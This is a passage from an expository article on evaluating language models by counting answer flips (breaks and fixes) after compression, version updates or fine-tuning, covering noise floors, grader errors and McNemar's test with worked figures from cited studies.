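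Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, while flips reached 13.6%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B lost only 0.15 points of accuracy but had flips on 6.4% of the questions. The gentlest 8-bit scheme had flips on 0.4%.

Unlike counting these flips, calculating KL divergence doesn't require an answer key. Across the combinations of model and compression scheme on MMLU, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.981, so KL divergence can be used in place of a flip count when the questions have no labelled answers.

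Felicio worked out how to convert between KL divergence and the share of positions where the top token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so halving the number of changed tokens means cutting the divergence to about a quarter. A small disturbance changes the margin in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so total variation needs hardly any conversion.

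KL divergence can mislead when comparing figures from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, KL divergence ranked the wrong copy as closer to its original in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it was wrong in 10.8% of pairs, while total variation was wrong in 1.3%.

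Margins also explain why compression causes about as many fixes as breaks, even though most models have more right answers than wrong ones. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so compression changes a larger share of them. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found an average margin of 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Their figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, compared with a third if the model had picked at random among the other three options. In total, 3.2% of the questions were breaks and 2.4% were fixes, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

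Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found the same pattern in reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can select the better ones or train on them. They treat compression as random noise added to the difference between two scores. The noise should reverse the decision about 16% of the time when that difference is as large as the typical noise, and about 2% of the time when it is twice as large. In each of the 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 89% of the reversals occurred where the difference was no more than twice the typical noise, although there were fewer reversals than they predicted. In one small reward model, compression changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

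It is less clear how much these flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' conversations out of ten. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.02, against 7.43 for the original. The same compression raised the score of Llama 2 13B from 6.52 to 6.81, even though that model had more flips on MMLU. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but noise could also explain part of the larger model's drop. They describe flips as "only a warning" that behaviour has changed.

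### Biased answers that trade places

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten models in five ways each and ran the 50 resulting models on 13 social bias datasets. One of these, BBQ, asks about people in situations too vague to support a conclusion, so the unbiased choice is that the answer can't be determined. Where the overall bias scores did not change significantly, 13–14% of responses on BBQ and on a word-association test still flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

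The 21% figure is less reliable because an automatic classifier judged those conversations. When one of the researchers checked the classifier's judgments on three other sets of free-text responses, they confirmed only 64 of the 100 changes it had flagged. The BBQ result doesn't depend on the classifier because the models chose from a fixed list of options.

Uncertainty, like margins, predicted which responses would change. Hua and colleagues measured it by how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain responses changed, compared with 6% of the least uncertain. To test whether uncertainty causes flips, they trained one small model to be less certain before compressing it, and more of its responses flipped. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips but doesn't prove it, because the training may have changed other things too.

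A stable overall score could also hide opposite changes for different groups. On average across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses on BBQ became 10.3 percentage points less common in questions about short people and 7 points more common in questions about men. Measuring answer agreement would show that answers changed in both cases, but not whether they became more or less biased.

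### Predicting which answers will break

Sheng and Lu tested whether such signals can pick out the individual answers that an update will break. They studied six updates between open models, such as Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately, because Llama 3 was so much stronger that the change was unlike an ordinary update.

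Sheng and Lu's baseline was the new model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option, and for a longer answer, it is the average log probability per token. Low confidence is already a useful warning, so a more complicated signal is worth calculating only if it improves the prediction. They therefore predicted breaks from confidence alone, then from confidence plus one other signal, and compared the results on questions they hadn't used to fit the predictions. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen break gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

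The ranges below cover the five ordinary updates. Likelihood drift is measured on the new model's text.

| Benchmark | Breaks per update | AUROC, confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 217–365 | 0.82 to 0.85 | does not apply |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 38–61 | 0.65 to 0.74 | does not apply |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31–132 | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
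| MATH (harder mathematics) | 115–248 | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–17 | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (programming) | 17–40 | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

No signal was best in every case. On multiple-choice questions, adding other signals, such as the old model's margin, to confidence rarely helped much. Likelihood drift helped most often on harder mathematics and programming, though not for every update. *Representation drift*, which measures how far a model's internal activations moved, was the best signal for some updates on MATH. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

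Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works well when correctness depends on one choice, but that a fluent, confident program can still fail because of a single line. This is plausible, but the programming evidence is limited. For the Mistral update on HumanEval, the old model solved only 43 of the problems they could use, and the update broke 10 of those. They split the problems into five groups and tested on one group at a time, so each test had two breaks to rank against six or seven answers that stayed right. A gain or loss of 0.1 from so few problems could easily be chance.

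The low-margin rule also carried over only partly from compression to version updates. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted later breaks with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, hardly better than guessing.

### Large changes can be good or bad

On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right, KL divergence between the two models' answers predicted breaks with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99. Every changed answer in that set is a break. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the range fell to 0.64–0.76, because fixes and switches between wrong answers also produce a large divergence. In question 1 of the four-option example, the divergence is 0.057 whether A is the right answer, which makes the change a break, or B is, which makes it a fix.

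Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and 41 of a programming model called Devstral. Across all versions, a higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Most of the correlation came from heavily compressed versions that were plainly worse. Among versions close to the original, which people would normally choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

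Nikolić and colleagues split the change in score into the number of flips and the share of them that are fixes:

fixes − breaks = flips × (2 × share of flips that are fixes − 1)

In the running example of 500 questions, 40 of the 65 flips are fixes, or 61.5%, and 65 × 0.23 gives the net gain of 15. Among the near-original versions, KL divergence correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but only weakly and inconsistently with the share that were fixes. In the same study, when only one of two compressed Qwen models solved a programming problem, it was the one with the lower divergence on that problem only 42–49% of the time. In a more extreme case from Felicio, two ways of removing weights from the same model produced equal divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

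This limits what a developer can automate. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest risk ratings back to the old model. For one update, tested on HumanEval, a signal based on token-level KL divergence recovered 5 of 17 breaks and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while using confidence as the signal recovered none. For another update, tested on GSM8K, a similar signal recovered 27% of the breaks, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because going back to the old model also undid fixes. Sheng and Lu picked these signals after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose one in advance will probably do worse.

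It is safer to use these measures to decide which answers people should check. If a team grades only the answers that changed, as Cormier and colleagues described for churn, there may still be too many to grade. Sorting them by divergence can put the largest shifts first, but the share of breaks among those won't be a fair estimate for the rest. To get a fair estimate, the team also has to grade a random sample of the changed answers.

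## Flips that appear when nothing has changed

Some of the answers that flip after an intervention would have flipped without it. An evaluator can estimate how many by running the unchanged model through the same evaluation again. This rerun is called a *frozen control*, and the number or rate of flips in it is the *noise floor*.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, measured the floor by asking 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same 294 questions twice with the same settings. Of the 4,116 pairs of answers, 115 were breaks and 106 were fixes, a flip rate of 5.4%. At that rate, the 500 questions in the running example would produce about 27 flips without any intervention, compared with the 65 observed with one.

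### How many flips to expect

When an unchanged model samples one answer per question in each of two independent runs, it gets a question with solve rate *p* right in the first run with probability *p* and wrong in the second with probability 1 − *p*. It therefore breaks the question with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the expected number of breaks is the sum of these probabilities over all questions. A fix has the same probability as a break, so on average noise produces equal numbers of each.

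The chance of a false break is 25% at a solve rate of 0.5, 16% at 0.8, 9% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. If the model can only guess among four options, its solve rate is 0.25 and the chance is about 19%.

Suppose that the model in the running example always gets 270 of the questions right, always gets 130 wrong, and has a solve rate of 0.8 on the other 100. Its average accuracy is still 70%. Two runs of this unchanged model would differ by an average of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 breaks and 16 fixes. The standard deviation of the number of breaks is about 3.7, so anywhere from 9 to 23 breaks would be unremarkable.

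Noise also pulls the break-to-fix ratio towards one. Subtracting 16 from each count in the running example lowers the ratio from 0.625 to 9/24, or 0.375. This correction is rough, because an intervention can also change the amount of noise. If the intervention raised the solve rate on the 100 uncertain questions to 1, none of them would break by chance, and the 20 or so that had been wrong would all become fixes.

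Accuracy alone doesn't determine the floor, which is the share of questions expected to break by chance. At 70% accuracy, the floor can range from zero, if every solve rate is 0 or 1, to 21%, if every solve rate is 0.7.

Wang separates two kinds of noise that matter here. *Prediction noise* is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. *Data noise* comes from having tested these questions and not others from the same source. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variances add up as follows, where *a* is the average accuracy:

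*a*(1 − *a*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across questions

In the example, this is 0.21 = 0.032 + 0.178. The first term on the right, the prediction noise, equals the expected negative flip rate of an unchanged model (16/500).

A frozen control on the same questions cannot detect data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers, one right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. Rerunning either model would produce no flips, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking. Repeated answers reduce only prediction noise, and reducing data noise takes more questions.

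Data noise is larger than prediction noise in the running example, but a paired comparison removes much of it because the hard questions tend to be hard for both models. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On such a test, an evaluator can therefore make the comparison much more precise by asking each question several times.

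### Why temperature 0 leaves some noise

Even with greedy decoding, a model on a real server often gives different answers to the same prompt. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

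In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They first ran the unchanged model twice on 200 competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding and got nine breaks and six fixes. An evaluator who saw those counts after an intervention might conclude that it had done more harm than good. They then found that 16 of the 200 verdicts flipped between two runs with 64 requests in progress at once, compared with four when requests ran one at a time.

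Batching was therefore the main cause, but sending requests one at a time couldn't remove all the noise. Xu and colleagues used a hosted service, so the server may still have combined their requests with other customers'. In one geometry problem, two greedy answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence. One ended with the correct answer of 180 degrees, and the other ended with 120.

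Other studies have found both larger and smaller floors. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compares runs of the same model after restarting the server. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests three models on tool calls, where the model must name a function and supply its arguments in a fixed format.

| Study | Test | Repeated runs | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
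| Lee | 294 questions of seven types, 14 models | 2 | 5.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 200 competition problems | 2, repeated three times | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,163 problems that the model solves about half the time | 2 | 18.9% |
| *Exact on Paper* | about 3,400 graded answers | 3, compared in pairs | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 tool calls, three models | 10 | 0.7% to 2.7% flipped at least once |

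A floor measured on one model or task may be badly wrong for another. In Lee's study, Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 on 294 questions. Programming had 73 flips and mathematics had one, although each had the same number of questions. Part of the 5.4% probably comes from ordinary sampling, because Lee requested temperature 0 from every model but at least one, Claude Sonnet 5, ignores that setting.

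Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as putting a neutral label around the request. They report that this moved results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning did, but they measured rewording by the spread of individual answers and rerunning by the spread of the whole test's score. With 150 questions, that difference in scale accounts for a factor of about 12, so a like-for-like comparison would show rewording moving results roughly 1 to 5 times as much as rerunning. Their figures still imply that between 0.3% and 4.4% of answers differed between any two wordings, which is enough to matter in a count of breaks.

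### Questions the model got right by luck

Evaluators sometimes select the questions that the old model got right and check whether the new model still gets them right. This overstates the number of breaks, because the old model got some of those questions right by luck.

In the first run, the model gets about 80 of the 100 questions with a solve rate of 0.8 right. If the evaluator keeps only those 80 and runs the unchanged model again, it will get about 16 wrong. These count as breaks, and there can be no fixes because every question kept was right the first time. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of items selected for an unusually good result to do worse the next time.

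The break rate has the same problem, because its denominator is the number of answers that were right in a single run. With 350 right answers and 16 false breaks, an unchanged model would have an expected break rate of 4.6%.

To correct the bias, the evaluator runs the old model again on the 80 chosen questions and uses this second run as the baseline for the new model. An unchanged model would get about 64 right in each of these two runs, with about 13 breaks and 13 fixes between them, so the flips would no longer all count as damage.

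Requiring the old model to answer a question correctly twice is a weaker remedy. Lee used this rule to score models, and it excludes most questions that a model rarely solves. But about 64 of the 100 questions would pass, and the old model would get about 13 of those wrong in a third run.

Xu and colleagues collected a fresh baseline for their set of 1,163 uncertain problems. To choose the set, they had Qwen3-8B answer 10,999 problems eight times each and kept those with solve rates close to one half. They used those answers only for selection, then collected 128 new answers to each chosen problem. The average solve rate was 52% in the selection run and 55% in the new one. The comparison did not use the selection run, so this shift could not create false breaks or fixes.

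### Solve rates with a buffer zone

When a model is uncertain about a problem, a single greedy answer is a poor measure of its ability to solve it. In Xu and colleagues' frozen control, one number-theory problem counted as a break even though its solve rate over 128 sampled answers was 89.8% both times. An algebra problem counted as a fix even though its solve rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

They therefore classified each problem by its solve rate and added a buffer zone. A problem counts as solved if its rate is at least 0.59 and as unsolved if it is below 0.41. Between those limits, it keeps its previous status. The width of the zone comes from the largest standard error that a solve rate can have with 128 samples:

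0.5 ± 2 × √(0.25/128) = 0.5 ± 0.088

On the 200 competition problems, this rule reduced the frozen model's nine breaks and six fixes to one break and no fixes. On the 1,163 uncertain problems, the flip rate fell from 18.9% to 0.8%. The remaining flips are partly due to the first measurement. It has no previous status to fall back on, so Xu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, and a problem that goes from 0.51 to 0.40 counts as a break.

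They used this rule to study two forms of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. STaR keeps the answers that match the answer key. The other form has no key and keeps the answers that agree with the majority of eight attempts. The table shows the results on the 1,163 problems after three rounds of training.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
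| STaR | 55.0% | 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Majority vote | 55.0% | 59.0% | 145 | 88 |
| Frozen control (median) | 55% | 55% | 10 | 8 |

Noise can explain only a small part of the 88 and 106 breaks. Across 20 comparisons between frozen runs, no solve rate moved by more than 0.234, but 58 of STaR's breaks and 60 of the majority-vote method's involved larger changes. When Xu and colleagues excluded the 325 problems that started inside the buffer zone, the frozen control had no flips, and the two methods still had 53 and 55 breaks.

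These counts are a poor guide to how much self-training would damage performance on an ordinary test, because the 1,163 problems were the ones whose answers were most likely to change. On the 200 competition problems, STaR broke one answer and the majority-vote method broke two, compared with a floor of one.

Xu and colleagues identify seven measurement failures in their own study, each of which would have led to a wrong conclusion.

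| Failure | Misleading result | What a check showed |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per problem | The frozen model breaks 1.5 problems for each one it fixes | One break and no fixes when measured by solve rate |
| Treating one success as a new ability | The frozen model "learns" 7 of 25 problems it had never solved | Each was a single right answer in 128 attempts |
| A fixed limit on answer length | The most effective training method looks the most harmful | Its answers had grown longer and hit the limit |
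| Too few problems | Two methods do equal damage | The pilot had 24 flips, and the comparison needed about 249 per method |
| One training run per method | Majority vote does less damage than STaR | Two more runs of each reversed the order |
| Too few safety prompts | Self-training lowers the refusal rate by 10 points | The drop did not hold up with 50 prompts in place of 10 |
| A noise floor measured once | Requiring two successes removes all false learning | In 110 frozen comparisons, 5.8% of unsolved problems still passed |

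The safety result remains uncertain. Three repetitions of the 50-prompt test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for the majority-vote method, although all three used the same saved models. The −11.5-point change was statistically significant by itself. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

### Does the Reliable Change Index work?

With 128 answers per question, the buffer zone is expensive. Cacioli tried to identify real changes with only ten, using the *Reliable Change Index* from clinical psychology. Therapists use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the error of the test. Cacioli's version treats each question as a patient:

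error of one model = SD of solve rates across questions × √(1 − reliability)

*S* = √(error of old model² + error of new model²)

index = (new solve rate − old solve rate) / *S*

Reliability here measures how closely the solve rates from half of the answers match those from the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the two Llama models, *S* was 0.085, so the threshold was a change of 0.167. For the Qwen models, the threshold was 0.107. With ten answers per question, solve rates move in steps of 0.1, so two more or two fewer right answers were enough for both groups of models.

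Of the 2,000 questions, Cacioli excluded those that both models always got right or always got wrong. Llama reliably improved on 33.7% of the remaining 952 questions and reliably got worse on 28.4%. Qwen improved on 46.9% of its remaining 652 questions and got worse on 39.0%.

The threshold is much too low for questions a model gets right only some of the time. Two identical models with a solve rate of 0.5 would differ by at least two right answers out of ten about 50% of the time, and with a solve rate of 0.8, about 39% of the time. The formula applies the average sampling error to every question. That average is low because Llama 3 got 1,430 of the 2,000 questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and those questions have little sampling error. At a solve rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/10), or 0.224, which would make the threshold 0.44.

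Cacioli acknowledges the single error estimate as a limitation but considers it conservative, because even more changes counted as reliable when the error was estimated separately by difficulty. This is weak reassurance, because solve rates within a group of similarly difficult questions have a small spread by construction, and a small spread lowers the formula's error estimate.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. One part of the paper gives 426 reliably changed questions, while another gives 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591. Neither count matches the statement that 56.4% of the 952 questions, or 537, moved by at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.167 should select exactly those 537 questions.

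To check against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recorded how many changes in one direction appeared in the top 5% of shuffles.

| | Improved | Got worse | 95th percentile after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 321 | 270 | 229 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 306 | 254 | 299 |

The shuffling appears to have kept every change and randomised only its direction. With 426 changed questions for Llama and 560 for Qwen, tossing a coin to decide whether each went up or down would give almost exactly the figures of 229 and 299. Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but it can't show that the changes exceed sampling noise, even though by these figures only Qwen's deteriorations could be chance.

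For Llama, the paper also compares counts that total 591 with a null based on 426. Its percentages for all 2,000 questions give about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below 229. The Llama results by subject are therefore no more reliable than the Qwen results.

Greedy decoding, which gives a single answer per question, flagged 83 of the 1,572 questions without a reliable change, or 5.3%. Cacioli gives this rate as 25%, but that is the share of flagged questions that had no reliable change.

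Regression to the mean affects the results when questions are grouped by difficulty. Among the Llama questions with an old solve rate of 0.8 or more, 105 got worse and none improved. Among those at 0.2 or less, 163 improved and none got worse. Cacioli attributes part of this pattern to regression. The same ten answers determined both a question's difficulty group and its starting point, so using ten fresh answers from the old model for one of them would have removed that part.

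Even so, some of the changes are real. The median shift among the 426 Llama questions was 0.5, so at least 213 shifted by at least that much. Even if all 952 questions had a solve rate of 0.5, two identical models would produce only about 39 shifts that large. The study supports the conclusion that many answers changed in both directions, but its counts of reliable changes are too high to use as break rates.

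Three answers per question, the minimum Cacioli recommends, are also too few for finding individual breaks. On a question with a solve rate of 0.5, two identical models would get different scores out of three about 69% of the time. Three answers gave a reliability of 0.90, but that figure describes how well the test separates easy questions from hard ones.

### Noise from training

A frozen control includes no training, so it can't show how much chance affects a fine-tuned model. Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data, can produce a noticeably different model.

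Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. After comparing training data and methods by accuracy for several weeks, they trained one version three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

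The number of breaks is at least as sensitive. Xu and colleagues trained each of their self-training methods with three seeds and scored them all on the same 175 problems.

| | Breaks / fixes, seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 19/27 | 17/23 | 10/22 |
| Majority vote | 11/20 | 29/19 | 24/18 |

With every seed, STaR fixed more problems than it broke. The majority-vote method did so with only the first of three seeds, so a researcher who ran just that seed would have recommended it.

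Whether differences between seeds count as noise depends on what the measurement is for. A company about to release a particular model needs to know what that model breaks, and those breaks are real even if another seed would have produced different ones. A researcher who claims that a training method causes few breaks has to show it with several seeds.

Repeating a full training run may be too expensive, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper indicator of how noisy a benchmark is. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. If a benchmark's scores varied more across these models, they also tended to vary more across the last saved versions from a single training run. In one run, the last 30 versions differed by up to 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science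 questions. Testing several late versions can therefore identify a noisy benchmark without further training, but it doesn't replace training with a second seed when the claim is about a method.

### Noise from the judge

Free-text answers often need a *judge model*, a language model that grades an answer or chooses the better of two. The judge's verdict may change even if the answers stay the same.

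In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat their verdicts on saved answers ten times at temperature 0. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and test. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests. On the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%.

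These flips mostly cancelled out in the totals. No model went from beating the reference model overall to losing to it when Gemini judged the answers again. But the flips don't cancel out in a count of individual breaks, because each reversed verdict can appear as a break or a fix.

An evaluator can measure the judge's noise separately by saving the old model's answers and having the judge mark them twice. A full frozen control generates new answers and judges them, so it measures the judge's noise and the model's together. Neither method reveals a judge's consistent preferences. Ayyagari expected particular outcomes in 15 comparisons between models. Twelve came out as expected in every rerun with Gemini as the judge, but only eight did so with every judge that marked them.

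### Answers cut off or misread

Rerunning the old model also can't reveal grading errors that only the new model's style triggers. These errors usually happen because a length limit cuts off the answer or because the program that extracts the final answer looks in the wrong place.

In *Phantom Gains*, the length limit made a successful training method look harmful. Besides testing self-training methods, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solutions written by a much larger model. Qwen3-8B learned the larger model's wordy style along with its mathematics. After one round, the share of answers that reached the 2,048-token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and answers cut off before their conclusion count as wrong. After three rounds, the model had 177 breaks and 161 fixes, the worst ratio of the three methods.

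Among answers that finished within the limit, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with 65.5% to 70.2% for STaR. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, since the finished answers may be to easier problems. Xu and colleagues excluded the method's break count from their conclusions because they couldn't separate the effect of lost ability from that of answer length, though an unfinished answer is still broken for a customer with the same limit.

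The rule a grader uses to find the answer can also add random errors. Many graders take the last number in the text when they find no clearly marked answer. In an unfinished calculation, that number may be right or wrong by chance. In one of Xu and colleagues' pilot runs, this rule supplied 78% of the answers, so they dropped it and marked responses with no clearly marked answer wrong. Random errors flip questions back and forth, while a consistently strict grader lowers accuracy both before and after the intervention, so much of its error cancels in the comparison.

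Kirouane and Petrocheilos found several such errors in their own work. They told models to put the answer on a separate line, but their grader used the last option mentioned anywhere in the text. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the grader recorded one of those options as its answer. On one test, this created a false difference of 29.8 points between two models. The grader also read all numbers in English format, so it read the Greek "114.200", which means 114,200, as 114.2.

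All 12 of their fine-tuned models had also seemed to lose some common sense, dropping 3 points on average. When they asked the same questions again and requested only a letter, the drop became a gain of 1.7 points. All 12 models had the same difficulty with the answer format, so their agreement had made the loss look more convincing than it was. The format problem also contributed to the seed noise. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs.

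An evaluator can catch many of these cases by recording why each answer counted as wrong. Lee keeps separate counts for answers that reached the length limit and answers that a program couldn't read. Chen and colleagues do the same for malformed tool calls, which made up 30% of one model's failures and less than 1% of another's. If the number of cut-off or unreadable answers rises after an intervention, the evaluator should read a sample of the breaks before attributing them to lost knowledge.

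### Measuring the floor more than once

Two runs give only one estimate of the noise floor. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) warns against treating such an estimate as an upper limit on the noise. If a frozen control shows a difference of 2.23 points, that alone doesn't establish whether an effect of 2.2 or 2.3 points is real.

*Exact on Paper* describes an automatic check that rejects a change to a server if the flip rate is too far above the floor. Three restarts of the same server differed on 25 to 62 answers, depending on the pair. When the two most similar restarts set the floor, the check rejected the third, although nothing had changed. The paper recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests in a different order, because the order varies in normal use.

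Three runs may still be too few to measure rare events. Xu and colleagues considered testing whether training had taught a model to solve new problems by requiring two right answers in 128 attempts at a problem it had never solved before. When they first compared runs of the unchanged model, none of the 25 unsolved problems passed this test by chance. With 11 runs, they could make 110 ordered comparisons, and the average rate of false successes was 5.8%. The majority-vote method's success rate was 4.8%, which had looked like real learning when the estimated rate of false successes was zero.

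They then checked how many runs would have been enough. With four runs, the estimated floor ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. With nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the value from all 11. These numbers apply to one statistic on 60 problems, so a more common event or a larger test would probably need fewer runs.

The frozen control also has to be measured as many times as the trained models. Xu and colleagues measured their trained models four times, once before training and once after each round. A control with two measurements had five breaks on the 1,163 problems. With four measurements, the median was eight, because each extra measurement gives a problem another chance to cross the buffer zone.

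For solve rates, a calculation can replace some of these runs. Xu and colleagues simulated a frozen model from each problem's average solve rate and got a median of four breaks and three fixes between two measurements. The real frozen runs had a median of three breaks and four fixes. This approach fails for greedy decoding, where in theory there should be no flips, but the frozen model changed 18.9% of its verdicts.

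The additional runs may already exist. A team that tests several interventions on one model often evaluates the unchanged model before each intervention, and each of those evaluations can serve as a frozen control. Xu and colleagues got their 11 runs this way. They spent $340 of the study's $3,171 on runs made specifically to measure noise floors.

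## Tests and intervals for small numbers of flips

A frozen control cannot detect data noise, so evaluators also need statistical tests and intervals for their counts of breaks and fixes. The right method depends on whether they want to know if fixes outnumber breaks, how large the break rate is, or whether it is below a *tolerance*, the largest break rate they will accept. In the running example, the evidence that fixes outnumber breaks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, the break rate could be from about 5% to 10%, and the data cannot show that it is below a tolerance of 5%. None of these methods removes the noise floor from the 25 breaks.

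### Do fixes outnumber breaks?

The usual method is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the *discordant pairs*, the questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. The exact version has four steps:

1. Add the breaks and fixes. The running example has 25 + 40 = 65 discordant pairs.
2. Suppose that the intervention was equally likely to cause a break or a fix, so that each discordant pair is like a coin toss.
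3. Calculate the probability of 25 or fewer heads in 65 tosses, which is 0.041.
4. Double it, because an equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising.

The result is a *p-value* of 0.082. If the intervention had no net effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The p-value is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, but one more fix and one fewer break would have lowered it to 0.046. This is a good reason to report the p-value itself, not just whether the result was significant.

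A small number of discordant pairs can give a significant result if the split is lopsided enough. Eight fixes and one break correspond to nine coin tosses with one head. Of the 512 possible sequences, ten have at most one head, and doubling 10/512 for a two-sided test gives p = 0.039. With five discordant pairs, even the most extreme result, five fixes and no breaks, gives p = 2/32, or 0.0625. Five or fewer discordant pairs therefore can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, however many questions the evaluator asked.

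*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on deliberately damaged recordings. Each of the 48 combinations of defect and rating scale had at most eight recordings. A method that treated the two sets of ratings as independent found seven significant differences, but only two remained significant under McNemar's test. In one case that did not, the humans noticed the damage in five of seven recordings and the AI judge in none. Even this large difference could not be significant under McNemar's test, because there were only five discordant pairs.

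McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between breaks and fixes. An intervention that breaks 100 answers and fixes 100 gets a p-value of 1, the same as one that breaks one answer and fixes one. The three possible versions of the running example, which all raise accuracy from 70% to 73%, also show how much the total number of flips matters.

| Breaks | Fixes | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
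| 0 | 15 | 15 | 0.00006 |
| 25 | 40 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 75 | 90 | 15 | 0.28 |

A report therefore needs the break rate as well as the test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives both for models that translate problems into formal code. When a language model reviewed and rewrote the code, it broke 11.8% of the correct translations. The paper's method, which accepts a rewrite only if automatic checks find fewer errors, broke 1.3%.

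Software packages offer several versions of McNemar's test, which can disagree near the cut-off. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two open models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The first model alone was right on 295 questions, and the second alone was right on 249. The exact p-value is 0.054, while a version based on the bell curve gives 0.049. A compromise called *mid-p* counts half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.064 for the running example.

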